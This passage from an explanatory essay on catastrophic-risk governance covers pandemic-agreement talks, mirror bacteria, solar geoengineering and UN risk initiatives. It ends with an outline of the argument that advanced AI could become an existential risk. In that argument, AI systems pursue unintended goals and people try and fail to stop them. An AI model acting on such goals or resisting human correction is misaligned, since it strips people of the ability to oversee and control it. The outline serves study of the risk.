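Once an outbreak begins, scientists need samples of the pathogen and its genetic sequence to develop tests and vaccines. The country where the outbreak begins has reasons to hesitate before sharing them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. When scientists in southern Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in 2021, other countries responded by banning flights from the region.

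The Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, is meant to offer something in return. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments, donating at least half of that share and selling WHO the rest.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement isn't in force. Countries can't sign or ratify it until WHO member states settle an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. After that, it needs 60 ratifications. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have produced no deal, and three more are due between January and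 March 2027, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*.

Much of the argument is about who can access genetic data and on what terms. Developed countries want to allow anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Open databases help scientists work quickly in an emergency, but if nobody knows which company used a sequence, the company can't be held to a promise to share the vaccine. The African Group proposes that countries or regions keep control of their samples and data. Manufacturers would sign one contract with the country or region for access and another with WHO to share the benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

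Even the basic terms remain unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, reports that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". In November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou, who had co-chaired the last stage of negotiations on the main agreement, returned to lead the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the talks in 2025.

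The agreement would do little to stop someone from making a pathogen, but it could reduce what the disaster researchers call vulnerability. A world that detects outbreaks early and vaccinates people everywhere would suffer less from a pandemic of any origin.

### Bacteria built in mirror image

Vaccines and immunity may be much less effective against mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would have the opposite form.

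Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. The body's enzymes struggle to break them down and the immune system largely ignores them, so they could be used as long-lasting drugs. Mirror molecules can't reproduce, and nobody proposes to ban them. But the same properties could be disastrous in a living bacterium, which can reproduce.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. Immune cells recognise germs using molecules that fit those on the germ, much as a glove fits one hand, and many of those immune molecules might not fit a mirror bacterium. The body also cuts up foreign proteins to prepare a stronger response, and mirror proteins resist cutting. Other animals and plants rely on similar defences. Outside the body, mirror bacteria would probably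 escape the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

A mirror bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients in nature than ordinary bacteria can. But some simple nutrients have no handedness, and the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust strain might survive and spread, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They thought making one was at least a decade away and would take large investments.

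Public accounts of mirror bacteria have sometimes made stronger claims than the *Science* article. Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) told readers that existing life would have no defence. In the passage it quotes from *Science*, the scientists wrote that mirror bacteria would "likely evade many immune mechanisms" and said they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. One of them, Vaughn Cooper, was blunter in an interview quoted in ZME Science's *Scientists Call for a Global Pause on Creating “Mirror Life”*, saying that infections would spread "without check". Nobody has tested that claim, and nobody could safely test it with a living mirror bacterium.

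Several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had begun work towards a mirror cell and stopped. In their article, the scientists urge other researchers not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to support such work, unless strong evidence emerges that mirror life would be safe. People rarely give up their own research goals for fear of the consequences, which makes the scientists' warning more credible, although it doesn't prove that they are right.

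Researchers have since met in Paris, Manchester and, in September 2026, Singapore. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells might, in some scenarios, spread past natural barriers. The Ukrainian site psm7.com reports that the UN wants international rules before the technology becomes available. In July RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. None of these recommendations binds a government or a laboratory.

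### Are the fears or the limits exaggerated?

British government science advisers say a bacterium's mirror-image structure might hide it from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, kz24.news reports. This possible weakness is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of catastrophe, but it offers only limited reassurance because some bacteria can kill by multiplying in the blood or tissues without entering cells.

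Other scientists object mainly to the proposed limits. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas compared a ban to outlawing the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes large mirror molecules, argues that a mirror organism is a long way off and that broad restrictions could harm useful research.

A ban on mirror organisms alone would disrupt very little today, since no medicine or industry depends on them. If regulators wait until one does, a ban will be much harder, as it was with CFCs. Zhu's concern applies more strongly to restrictions on intermediate technologies. Some tools that would make mirror drugs cheaper would also bring a mirror cell closer, and researchers disagree about which of those tools are safe to develop.

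The Biological Weapons Convention would prohibit building a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but it might not prohibit a scientist from building one for peaceful research. For now, the main protection is that mirror bacteria are very difficult to build and that the people best able to build them have decided not to.

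## Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to cool the planet. Nobody has deployed it, but doing so would take much less new science than building a mirror bacterium. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament, reports its contributors' view that solar geoengineering could never solve climate change on its own. Carbon dioxide would keep building up in the air and making the oceans more acidic, so solar geoengineering could at most hold temperatures down while countries cut their emissions.

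### Particles, planes and money

In the most studied method, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turns into tiny reflective droplets. Volcanoes can do the same, as when Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 15 million tonnes of the gas in 1991, and the world was about 0.5°C cooler the next year. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that pollution from fossil fuels already masks about 0.5°C of warming by reflecting sunlight. But that pollution stays low in the atmosphere and falls as acid rain within weeks. Particles in the stratosphere last 12 to 18 months, so much less sulphur dioxide is needed for the same cooling.

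Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts more. Reflecting an extra 4/240 of that sunlight, or 1.7%, would roughly cancel the warming from a doubling. Since a doubling would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, cooling it by one degree would require reflecting a little over half a per cent of the sunlight. Published estimates of the sulphur dioxide needed for that degree range from about 8 to 16 million tonnes a year. According to Roberts, scientists also disagree by a factor of two about the basic physics of the particles it forms.

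In 2020 the aviation specialist Wake Smith estimated that stratospheric aerosol injection would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, which is less than 0.02% of world economic output. His estimate covers delivering the material to the stratosphere but not any damage it might do. No existing aircraft can carry heavy loads to the best height in the tropics, about 20 km, so a full programme would need a new fleet and years of preparation. The stratosphere begins lower near the poles, and a 2025 study led by Alistair Duffey of University College London found that modified versions of today's large jets could spray there, though each tonne would have only about a third of the usual effect.

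### Why one country could begin alone

Every country would welcome the deflection of an asteroid, the earlier example of a public good that needs a single best effort, but countries would disagree about how far to cool the planet. Suppose country A wants no cooling, B wants 0.5°C and C wants 1.5°C, and each can afford to act. If B stops at 0.5°C, C adds another degree, and all three get 1.5°C of cooling. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem, because whoever wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone. A could undo the cooling only by deliberately warming the planet or by making C stop.

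A poor country could probably not run a solar geoengineering programme against the wishes of the great powers, but a great power, or a country with the backing of one, could. The planes would need airfields and would have to keep flying for decades, in plain view of other countries' satellites, so a rival could impose sanctions or attack the runways. A start-up could make only a token effort by itself, but it could also build the equipment and sell the service to a government.

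### Rainfall, rivals and weaker emission cuts

The effects on rainfall depend heavily on where the particles go. Jim Haywood of the UK Met Office and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that three of the four driest summers in the Sahel between 1900 and 2010 followed large volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere. In their model, spraying particles only in the northern hemisphere caused drought in the Sahel, while spraying only in the southern hemisphere increased rainfall there. A northern country that sprayed only in its own hemisphere could therefore ruin harvests in West Africa.

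Balanced spraying looks much safer. Peter Irvine, David Keith and colleagues modelled a programme that halves the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In their 2019 results, changes in water supply and extreme rain got worse on less than 0.4% of ice-free land. However, they simulated the programme by dimming the sun, which leaves out the complex behaviour of real particles. Sulphate droplets also give leftover chlorine more surface to react on, so they could delay the recovery of the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol.

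Keith, now at the University of Chicago, told a New York panel in September 2026 that 25 years of research had found "no showstoppers", according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). He was referring to small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres, and he acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance. Governance also affects the physical risk, because no treaty would keep a programme small or balanced.

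Even a careful programme could start a conflict. Droughts also happen naturally, so scientists might need many years of data to tell whether the spraying had caused a particular one. If the monsoon failed in India a year after China began spraying, Indian voters would probably blame China before scientists could establish the cause.

Governments and oil companies might also use the prospect of cheap cooling as an excuse to cut emissions more slowly. The evidence from individuals is mildly reassuring. In a German experiment published in 2016, people who had learned about stratospheric particles bought slightly more carbon offsets than people who hadn't. But governments that sell oil have a financial interest that the participants lacked, and may respond very differently.

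### If the spraying stopped

Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow if a large programme ended suddenly. The particles fall out within a few years, while the carbon dioxide stays. If a particle lasts *τ* years on average, the share of the shield left after *t* years is:

share left = e^(−t/τ)

If *τ* is one year, 37% is left after one year, 14% after two and 5% after three. Temperatures would rise more slowly than that because the oceans take time to warm. But if a programme had been offsetting 1°C of warming and 0.7°C of it came back within a decade, the planet would warm almost three times as fast as it does now. Animals, plants and farmers would have much less time to adapt than under ordinary climate change. Stopping gradually would avoid the shock, but it could take many decades, during which countries would have to reduce emissions or remove carbon dioxide from the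 air.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that the danger of an interruption is smaller than people assume. Countries would have several months before temperatures rose much, and any of several countries could use spare aircraft to take over. Their argument is convincing for a strike, a coup or the loss of one airbase, but it doesn't cover a disaster that disables all the countries able to take over.

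Some researchers regard that case as a possible route to extinction. *Double Catastrophe*, a 2013 paper by Seth Baum and colleagues, describes a pandemic or nuclear war that destroys society's ability to keep spraying, so that survivors then face rapid warming. They counted human extinction among the plausible worst outcomes, though they found the result hard to predict. After a nuclear war, soot might cool the planet first, giving survivors years of cold followed by a jump in heat. Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp reached a similar view in 2021. They worried most about the latent risk, which grows with the amount of warming a programme hides. Nobody has put a credible probability on any of this, and it requires a global catastrophe to have happened already. A programme that hid only a few tenths of a degree would add little to that catastrophe.

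Warming without geoengineering also does great harm. According to POST, the world had warmed by 1.4°C by 2025 and is heading for about 2°C by 2050. A 2024 study by Anthony Harding, Keith and colleagues estimated that one degree of solar cooling late this century would prevent a net total of about 400,000 deaths from heat and cold a year, mostly in hot, poor countries, though the uncertainty range was wide enough to include an increase in deaths. Ord put the existential risk from climate change at only about one in a thousand, so the case for geoengineering depends much more on reducing deaths and hardship than on preventing human extinction.

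### Rules with little force

In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country except the United States has joined, adopted the closest thing to a global rule on geoengineering. The text, in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, calls for no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis and governments have considered the risks. It exempts small studies "in a controlled setting" if their possible effects are assessed first.

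People often call the 2010 decision a moratorium, but it only "invites" governments to consider it as guidance. It also doesn't specify whether a balloon in the open sky counts as a controlled setting. A later decision, quoted in InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*, describes existing international law as an "incomplete basis for global regulation". When members reaffirmed the 2010 text in 2024, Saudi Arabia alone forced them to delete a passage expressing concern about uncontrolled field experiments, according to the campaign group ETC Group (2024).

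Members of the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, have adopted a stronger but narrower rule. In 2012 a company spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off Canada, hoping to feed plankton and salmon. The next year, the members adopted an amendment that would prohibit listed methods of marine geoengineering except for genuine research under a permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, which is meant to remove carbon dioxide. Members have since discussed other methods, including spraying sea salt into clouds to whiten them. But the amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the members accept it, and after ten years just six had done so. Even if it took effect, it would not apply to aircraft in the stratosphere.

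### Failure in Nairobi

The UN Environment Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, has twice failed to agree even to study solar geoengineering. Switzerland withdrew both proposals before a vote when it saw there was no consensus.

In 2019 Switzerland and nine other countries asked for a report on solar geoengineering and on removing carbon dioxide from the air. ETC Group (2019) lists Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Senegal among the sponsors. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil blocked the proposal, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Resolution on Geoengineering* (2019). Supporters had already offered to reduce the study to a compilation of existing information, but the Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* describes a deeper disagreement about its purpose. Some countries wanted the study to lead to international control, while others wanted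 to avoid restrictions.

In February 2024 Switzerland proposed a group of experts to review the evidence. Senegal and Guinea had agreed to sponsor the draft and then dropped out. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, describe three main camps in the talks. Both of them favour a ban, but their account of who wanted what is detailed:

| | African group | European Union | United States, often with Saudi Arabia |
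|---|---|---|---|
| What to study | Risks only, including effects on society | A broad range of effects, with a reference to precaution | Possible benefits as well as risks, without ethics or regulation |
| Who should lead | Governments, through the UN | Governments should take part | An existing network of climate scientists |

The African group also wanted the text to mention a 2023 decision by Africa's environment ministers, which called for a global mechanism to ensure that nobody uses the technology. Countries including Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu supported the group. According to IISD (2024), which reports on UN environmental talks, some delegates also complained that poorer countries knew too little about the science to negotiate as equals, and some feared that any resolution would make the technology look acceptable.

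By the end, the draft called only for options for a public register of who was doing what. Pasztor (2024), in *UNEA6 fails to adopt SRM resolution*, called the failure to adopt it a missed opportunity. A register seems unlikely to have committed anyone to deployment, and it might have helped the most suspicious countries. Their distrust makes more sense given that most of the research takes place in rich countries, which would have supplied and interpreted the information.

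When the Assembly met again in December 2025, nobody proposed anything on the subject. The next session is due in December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7*. Since the 2025 session, the EU has moved closer to the African position. Its governments called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026, according to Church's *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026). Church, who campaigns against geoengineering, also describes a working paper that the UN Environment Programme published in May. It concluded that the science doesn't support the technology as a climate solution, but it called for more research, which she thinks will make the idea seem normal.

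### Companies and outdoor experiments

In 2022 an American start-up released balloons in Mexico carrying small amounts of reflective material and sold "cooling credits". It had not consulted the government or local people, according to Foreign Policy's *Solar Geoengineering Is Coming. It’s Time to Regulate It* (2023). Mexico announced that it would block such activities, and the company continued in the United States, where Tennessee and Florida have since passed bans.

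Stardust is a much more serious company. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that it wants governments as its customers. According to POST, the world spent about $340 million on solar geoengineering research between 2007 and 2025, half of it public money, so a firm with $75 million is large for this field. Its investors will make money only if some government decides to buy. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company's own tests would help to show whether the particles are safe.

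Britain is paying for five small outdoor experiments through ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, although the government says it has no plans to deploy the technology. Such experiments typically release between a kilogram and a tonne of material, or none at all. One British project was designed to carry mineral dust up on a balloon and bring it back down.

Even tests that release no material can meet strong opposition. In 2021 a Harvard team cancelled a balloon flight that would only have tested equipment, planned from a space centre in northern Sweden, after the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected. In October 2026 a German student experiment on how chalk particles reflect sunlight flew from the same space centre, as the German space agency reported in *Von Mikroplastik in der Luft bis zum Strahlenschutz mit Pilzen* (2026).

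Small experiments can show how particles form and reflect light, but not how years of spraying would affect the monsoon. Church argues that only prolonged, large-scale use could test that, which would mean experimenting on the whole planet. Volcanic eruptions provide some evidence without that risk, though a single eruption is a poor guide to a programme that lasts for decades.

### The argument over a ban

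In 2022 a group of academics proposed an international non-use agreement. Governments that joined would promise not to deploy solar geoengineering, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. They would also oppose treating it as a policy option in international bodies. Biermann and Gupta report that more than 500 scholars from 67 countries had signed the call by 2024.

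African governments' support for non-use differs from the position many developing countries take on nuclear power or vaccines, where they want richer countries to share more. A country without a reactor or a vaccine factory goes without the product, but the cooling from solar geoengineering would reach every country, whoever flew the planes. African governments would lack a say in how much cooling there was and where the rain fell. A ban looks better than a programme run by others, particularly if rich countries then used the programme to avoid cutting their own emissions.

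Many scientists want research to continue under stricter rules. In 2021, the US National Academies recommended a five-year research programme of $100 million to $200 million, with public oversight and limits on outdoor experiments. Supporters say that without research, a government facing extreme heat might use a technology that nobody had studied properly. Opponents reply that research creates careers, companies and equipment that make later use more likely, and Stardust's plans lend some support to their argument.

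Some people in vulnerable countries disagree with their governments. In 2018, twelve scholars from developing countries, including Atiq Rahman of Bangladesh, wrote in *Nature* that such countries should lead research on solar geoengineering because they have the most to gain or lose. A later survey of more than 30,000 people in 30 countries found more support for the technology in the global South than in the North. A country that expects deadly heat or the loss of its coast could reasonably object to a permanent ban on a technology that might help, especially when richer countries have not cut their emissions fast enough.

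*UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports a range of views on solar geoengineering from civil society and youth groups in Nairobi, including support for a ban. Many opposed deployment but still wanted to learn about the science. One representative said that not talking about it "doesn’t stop it from being decided somewhere else". Hassan and Thompson's organisation promotes public discussion of the technology, so people who wanted to discuss it may have been more likely to seek them out.

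A moratorium on deployment that still allowed research would keep later deployment possible. Compliance would also be fairly easy to check, since nobody could hide a fleet large enough to cool the planet. But the full non-use agreement would also prohibit outdoor experiments, and inspectors could easily miss one that used a small balloon. Either kind of agreement would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, which has the money and aircraft to act alone, has resisted even a UN study.

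## The United Nations' attempt to cover all catastrophic risks together

Nuclear weapons, CFCs, biological weapons and solar geoengineering have been argued over separately, often with poor results. Since about 2021, parts of the UN have tried to address the worst dangers together, whatever their cause. Much of this work began in disaster policy, which usually deals with floods and earthquakes.

### A disaster plan with a very wide scope

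In March 2015, governments met in Sendai, Japan, and adopted a plan to reduce disaster risk. The plan, the UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2015), applies to large and small disasters, frequent and rare ones, and natural and man-made hazards. It specifically includes technological and biological hazards, so it would cover an engineered pandemic. But the framework isn't a treaty. Each state has the main responsibility for reducing its own risks, and a state that does nothing faces no penalty.

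The Sendai Framework's targets suit ordinary disasters much better than catastrophic ones. One target is to lower the average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 compared with 2005–2015. That works for floods, which kill people every year. But a government that halved the chance of an engineered pandemic would see no change in its country's disaster death rate, because no such pandemic has happened yet.

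In 2023, halfway through the plan, the UN reviewed progress. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva non-profit that works on global catastrophic risks, searched the review's national reports and found that almost none mentioned technological risk.

### How existential risk entered the review

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which oversees the framework, asked the Simon Institute to study existential risk. The resulting UNDRR report, *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), concentrates on AI and biotechnology. In the introduction, UNDRR claims that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits, but that this is "no longer the case". Nobody has measured the risks well enough to support such a confident comparison.

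According to the Simon Institute, the study sets out 30 strategies for governing the two technologies, and the official review cites it several times. The review also mentions existential risk, advanced AI and the dual uses of synthetic biology, subjects that disaster officials rarely discuss.

The Institute says it led the campaign to draw attention to these subjects. It spoke at the UN's disaster conference in 2022 and at the review meeting in 2023, and it paid for the survey behind the next UN report. UN offices often rely on outside experts, so this involvement was not improper. But it makes the appearance of "existential risk" in UN documents weak evidence that governments had independently reached the same conclusion. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that a small group defines the danger for everyone else is somewhat persuasive here.

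### Choosing ten hazards out of 302

UNDRR and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, had already compiled a list of 302 hazards. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) looked for those that could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. Its seven authors came from UNDRR, the Council, the Simon Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and University College London.

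They reviewed the literature, held two expert consultations and surveyed specialists linked to UNDRR, using 254 responses. They ranked each hazard by how far respondents agreed that it could escalate:

agreement = yes answers ÷ (yes answers + no answers)

International armed conflict got 26 yes answers and no dissent, or 100%. Flash floods got 38 yes and 39 no, or 49%. Stauffer and colleagues dropped hazards with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest agreement:

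- **Geological:** volcanic gases and aerosols.
- **Biological:** deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms.
- **Technological:** nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices.
- **Social:** international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes.

Respondents also pointed out that climate change and AI were missing from the original 302 hazards. Stauffer and colleagues added them as "drivers" that can make many other hazards worse.

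This method measures agreement rather than severity. A hazard would rank equal with armed conflict if five people assessed it and all said yes. The list omits asteroid impacts but includes algal blooms, although the account of them describes poisoned seafood and dead fish and doesn't explain how they could kill a tenth of humanity. The ten hazards are a reasonable starting point for discussion, but a government shouldn't use them to set its budget.

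Stauffer and colleagues then listed ten traits that such hazards tend to share. They can grow exponentially, reach the whole world, spread from one sector to another, change societies irreversibly and overwhelm emergency services. They also erode trust, involve great uncertainty and require governments to share responsibility. Many come from technology, and many are new. Some of these traits add little information, since hazards chosen for their global potential are bound to have global reach.

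The past failures matched to each trait are more useful. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, the World Health Organization and the affected countries reacted slowly while the disease spread exponentially, and more than 11,000 people died. In 2011, two research groups made bird flu spread more easily between mammals before governments had decided how to oversee such work.

The report recommends that governments plan for the hazards with the greatest potential to escalate, as well as the most frequent ones. It calls for central government to take charge, because emergency agencies can't handle risks of this size alone. It also recommends helping countries with weaker institutions and looking for "circuit-breakers", actions that stop a disaster from growing.

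### Risk-informed development

The same reports promote risk-informed development, the idea that development plans should account for the dangers they create. Mami Mizutori, then head of UNDRR, told Prensa Latina that human decisions cause many disasters and that countries should reduce risk in every decision. For a road or a housing estate, this can simply mean not building on a flood plain.

For a risky technology, planners would have to count losses abroad as well as at home, which governments have little incentive to do. They would also have to estimate how likely those losses are. Suppose a laboratory brings its country $15 million a year more than it costs, and has a 0.1% yearly chance of an escape that would do $20 billion of damage worldwide. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so the world would be $5 million a year better off without the laboratory.

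If the chance of an escape were 0.01%, the expected damage would be only $2 million and the laboratory would clearly be worth having. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI and engineered pathogens differ by more than a factor of ten, so the calculation can show what the decision depends on but can't settle it.

India's representative at the 2023 meeting, Pramod Kumar Mishra, raised the same difficulty. According to the Simon Institute's record, he accepted that AI carries risks but compared it with nuclear energy and the internet, which also brought benefits and dangers. He asked whether governments wanted to spread fear that AI could destroy the world, or to encourage its use. At an earlier UN meeting, Rios Rojas made the case for preventing existential risks (*Statement from Clarissa Rios Rojas on behalf of CSER*, 2022). As a Peruvian, she acknowledged that countries in the global South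 also had more immediate problems.

### What Guterres proposed and what governments adopted

UN Secretary-General António Guterres put existential risk on the wider UN agenda in September 2021 with his report *Our Common Agenda*. In a passage that Stauffer and colleagues quote, he wrote that some global threats "are even existential" and called for more work to identify them. He proposed new ways to respond to crises, look ahead and represent future generations.

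The most controversial proposal was the emergency platform, a set of procedures for bringing governments, UN agencies, banks and companies together in any kind of global crisis. In 2021 Guterres wanted any large enough crisis to trigger it automatically. In a more detailed paper in 2023, he asked the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene it. Possible triggers included a pandemic, the release of a biological agent, a major cyberattack and an unforeseen event.

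World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, together with a Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI. The Pact warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but governments weakened all three of these proposals:

| Purpose | Guterres's proposal | What governments adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a global crisis | An emergency platform, with standing authority to convene it | A request that the Secretary-General consider ways to improve the UN's response "within existing authorities" |
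| Looking ahead | A report on foresight and global risks every five years | General support for foresight, with no fixed schedule for a risk report |
| Representing future generations | A special envoy | An acknowledgement of the proposal, without creating the post |

Earlier drafts of the Pact asked the Secretary-General to prepare procedures for emergency platforms, but the final text leaves out the term "emergency platform". The final text defines a "complex global shock" as an event that severely disrupts a significant proportion of countries and people and affects several sectors. An armed conflict alone doesn't count. The response must respect national ownership and consent, and must not duplicate the work of existing UN bodies.

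Some governments objected even to this. Just before the Assembly adopted the Pact by consensus, Russia tried to add a paragraph barring the UN from intervening in matters within a country's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment.

The UN published a Global Risk Report in 2025, based on a survey about 28 risks, but the Pact for the Future doesn't require another report. Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. The Pact doesn't give his successor standing authority to launch an emergency platform or require them to appoint an envoy. Governments are due to review the Pact in 2028.

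The envoy follows a failed attempt in 2012 to create a UN ombudsman for future generations (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024, *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*).

### Which risks have few rules?

Rhodes and Kemp completed their survey of global governance in 2019 and republished it in 2024. They examined eight kinds of hazard, along with inequality and ecological collapse as underlying causes of vulnerability. For each, they mapped the main treaties, organisations and expert networks and judged what was missing.

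They didn't try to count every instrument, and a count could have been misleading. One database they cite lists 1,300 environmental agreements among groups of countries, yet they found that nitrogen, phosphorus and fresh water were largely neglected. The size of the institutions also matters. In 2019 the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and a yearly budget of €70 million, while the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff.

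Their main findings for particular hazards were:

| Hazard | What existed in 2019 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties and a large inspection agency | Preparation for the aftermath |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Broad coverage | Verification, and adequate health systems in many countries |
| Climate change | Broad coverage | Plans for extreme warming or sudden tipping points |
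| Asteroids | Good monitoring and warning | Preparation for an impact |
| Supervolcanoes | Networks of scientists | An organisation with a mandate, and standard alert levels |
| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions | Almost any binding rule |
| Highly capable AI | Voluntary efforts by companies and researchers | Any international law made for it |

The entry on AI is out of date because the UN has since created bodies to assess and discuss AI, though not to limit it. Other gaps remain. According to a December 2025 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, summarised by the World Academy of Art and Science, there is a coordinated response to asteroids but nothing comparable for tipping points in the climate and ecosystems.

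The attention a risk gets doesn't always match its likelihood. Rhodes and Kemp point out that supereruptions are far more frequent than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts, yet the international arrangements for asteroids are much better. Engineers might deflect an asteroid but can't stop an eruption, which helps explain the difference but doesn't excuse the lack of preparation. Stauffer and colleagues give a one-in-six chance per century of a large eruption of a kind more common than supereruptions, and they found no global fund dedicated to preparing for one.

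Rhodes and Kemp also doubted that UNDRR and the Sendai Framework had a mandate for catastrophic risks, because both concentrated on smaller natural disasters. They were right about this focus in practice, but the framework's text allows UNDRR to address a wider range of risks than they suggest.

### One body or many?

A single body responsible for all major risks could take on those that no existing institution handles, and warn of new dangers before they have their own treaty or agency. Duncan Cass-Beggs, a former foresight official at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told the 2023 meeting that no part of government or the UN was clearly responsible for AI risk. He said the ministries most involved with AI usually want to promote it.

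A UN effort covering all catastrophic risks could prepare for effects that several disasters share. A nuclear war, a supereruption and a large asteroid impact could all block sunlight and ruin harvests. In each case, the world would need emergency food production and an agreement to keep grain moving between countries. Separate nuclear, volcano and asteroid bodies would each be tempted to leave that planning to the others.

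Preventing disasters is a different kind of work. The skills an inspector needs to account for plutonium are of little use for checking DNA orders, so a general office would have to hire specialists for each. A single forum would also let one quarrel block several agreements. The dispute over Iran caused the 2026 nuclear conference to fail, but work on the ozone layer continued.

More coordination can lead to duplicated work. According to Sundaram and Mani, one plan for responding to a deliberate biological attack already involves more than a dozen organisations, including the World Health Organization, Interpol and several UN offices. An emergency platform would have to bring these organisations together without becoming another body they must consult.

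Deciding when an emergency begins is also hard. When the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it knew of 98 cases outside China. The outbreak would hardly have met the Pact's definition of a complex global shock, because most countries had not yet suffered serious disruption. A looser definition would allow earlier action but also more false alarms and political misuse. In 2022, for example, Russia formally accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Sundaram and Mani, the Security Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence.

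Dividing the work therefore looks better than either extreme. One small office could watch for neglected risks and organise shared preparations for food and health, while separate agreements set limits on particular technologies. This might not need a new institution. Maxime Stauffer of the Simon Institute told the 2023 meeting that governments mainly needed to apply the existing Sendai Framework.

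### Would an emergency platform give the UN new powers?

In 2023 conservative commentators in the United States warned that Guterres's emergency platform would give the UN sweeping powers over national governments. They pointed out that the Secretary-General would decide when to activate the platform and could extend it, and that the proposal referred to holding participants to their commitments.

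The legal terms were much narrower. The platform would have been a temporary set of procedures, with no troops, courts or taxes of its own, and participants would have made their own commitments. The General Assembly can't give a Secretary-General power to order a lockdown or seize a country's vaccines, because its own resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. Binding orders to states would still have had to come from the Security Council, subject to the usual vetoes.

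The critics had some reason to worry about the Secretary-General's influence. Whoever declares a global emergency can direct attention and money towards it, and standing authority would have let the Secretary-General do so without asking governments each time. The critics removed that authority from the final text. But even the original platform could only have asked governments to share grain or vaccines, and in a severe crisis many would probably have refused.

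## The evidence that advanced AI could become an existential risk

No AI system has come close to wiping out humanity, so the case for existential risk rests on an argument about what more capable systems might do. Researchers can test its early steps on today's systems, but not its last ones. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Developers build AI systems that outperform people at tasks such as planning, scientific research and computer hacking.
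2. Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment.
3. The systems can act in the world, for instance by running software, moving money or giving people instructions.
4. People don't notice the problem in time, or they try to stop the systems and fail.
5. The harm is permanent, because everyone dies or humanity loses control of its future for good.

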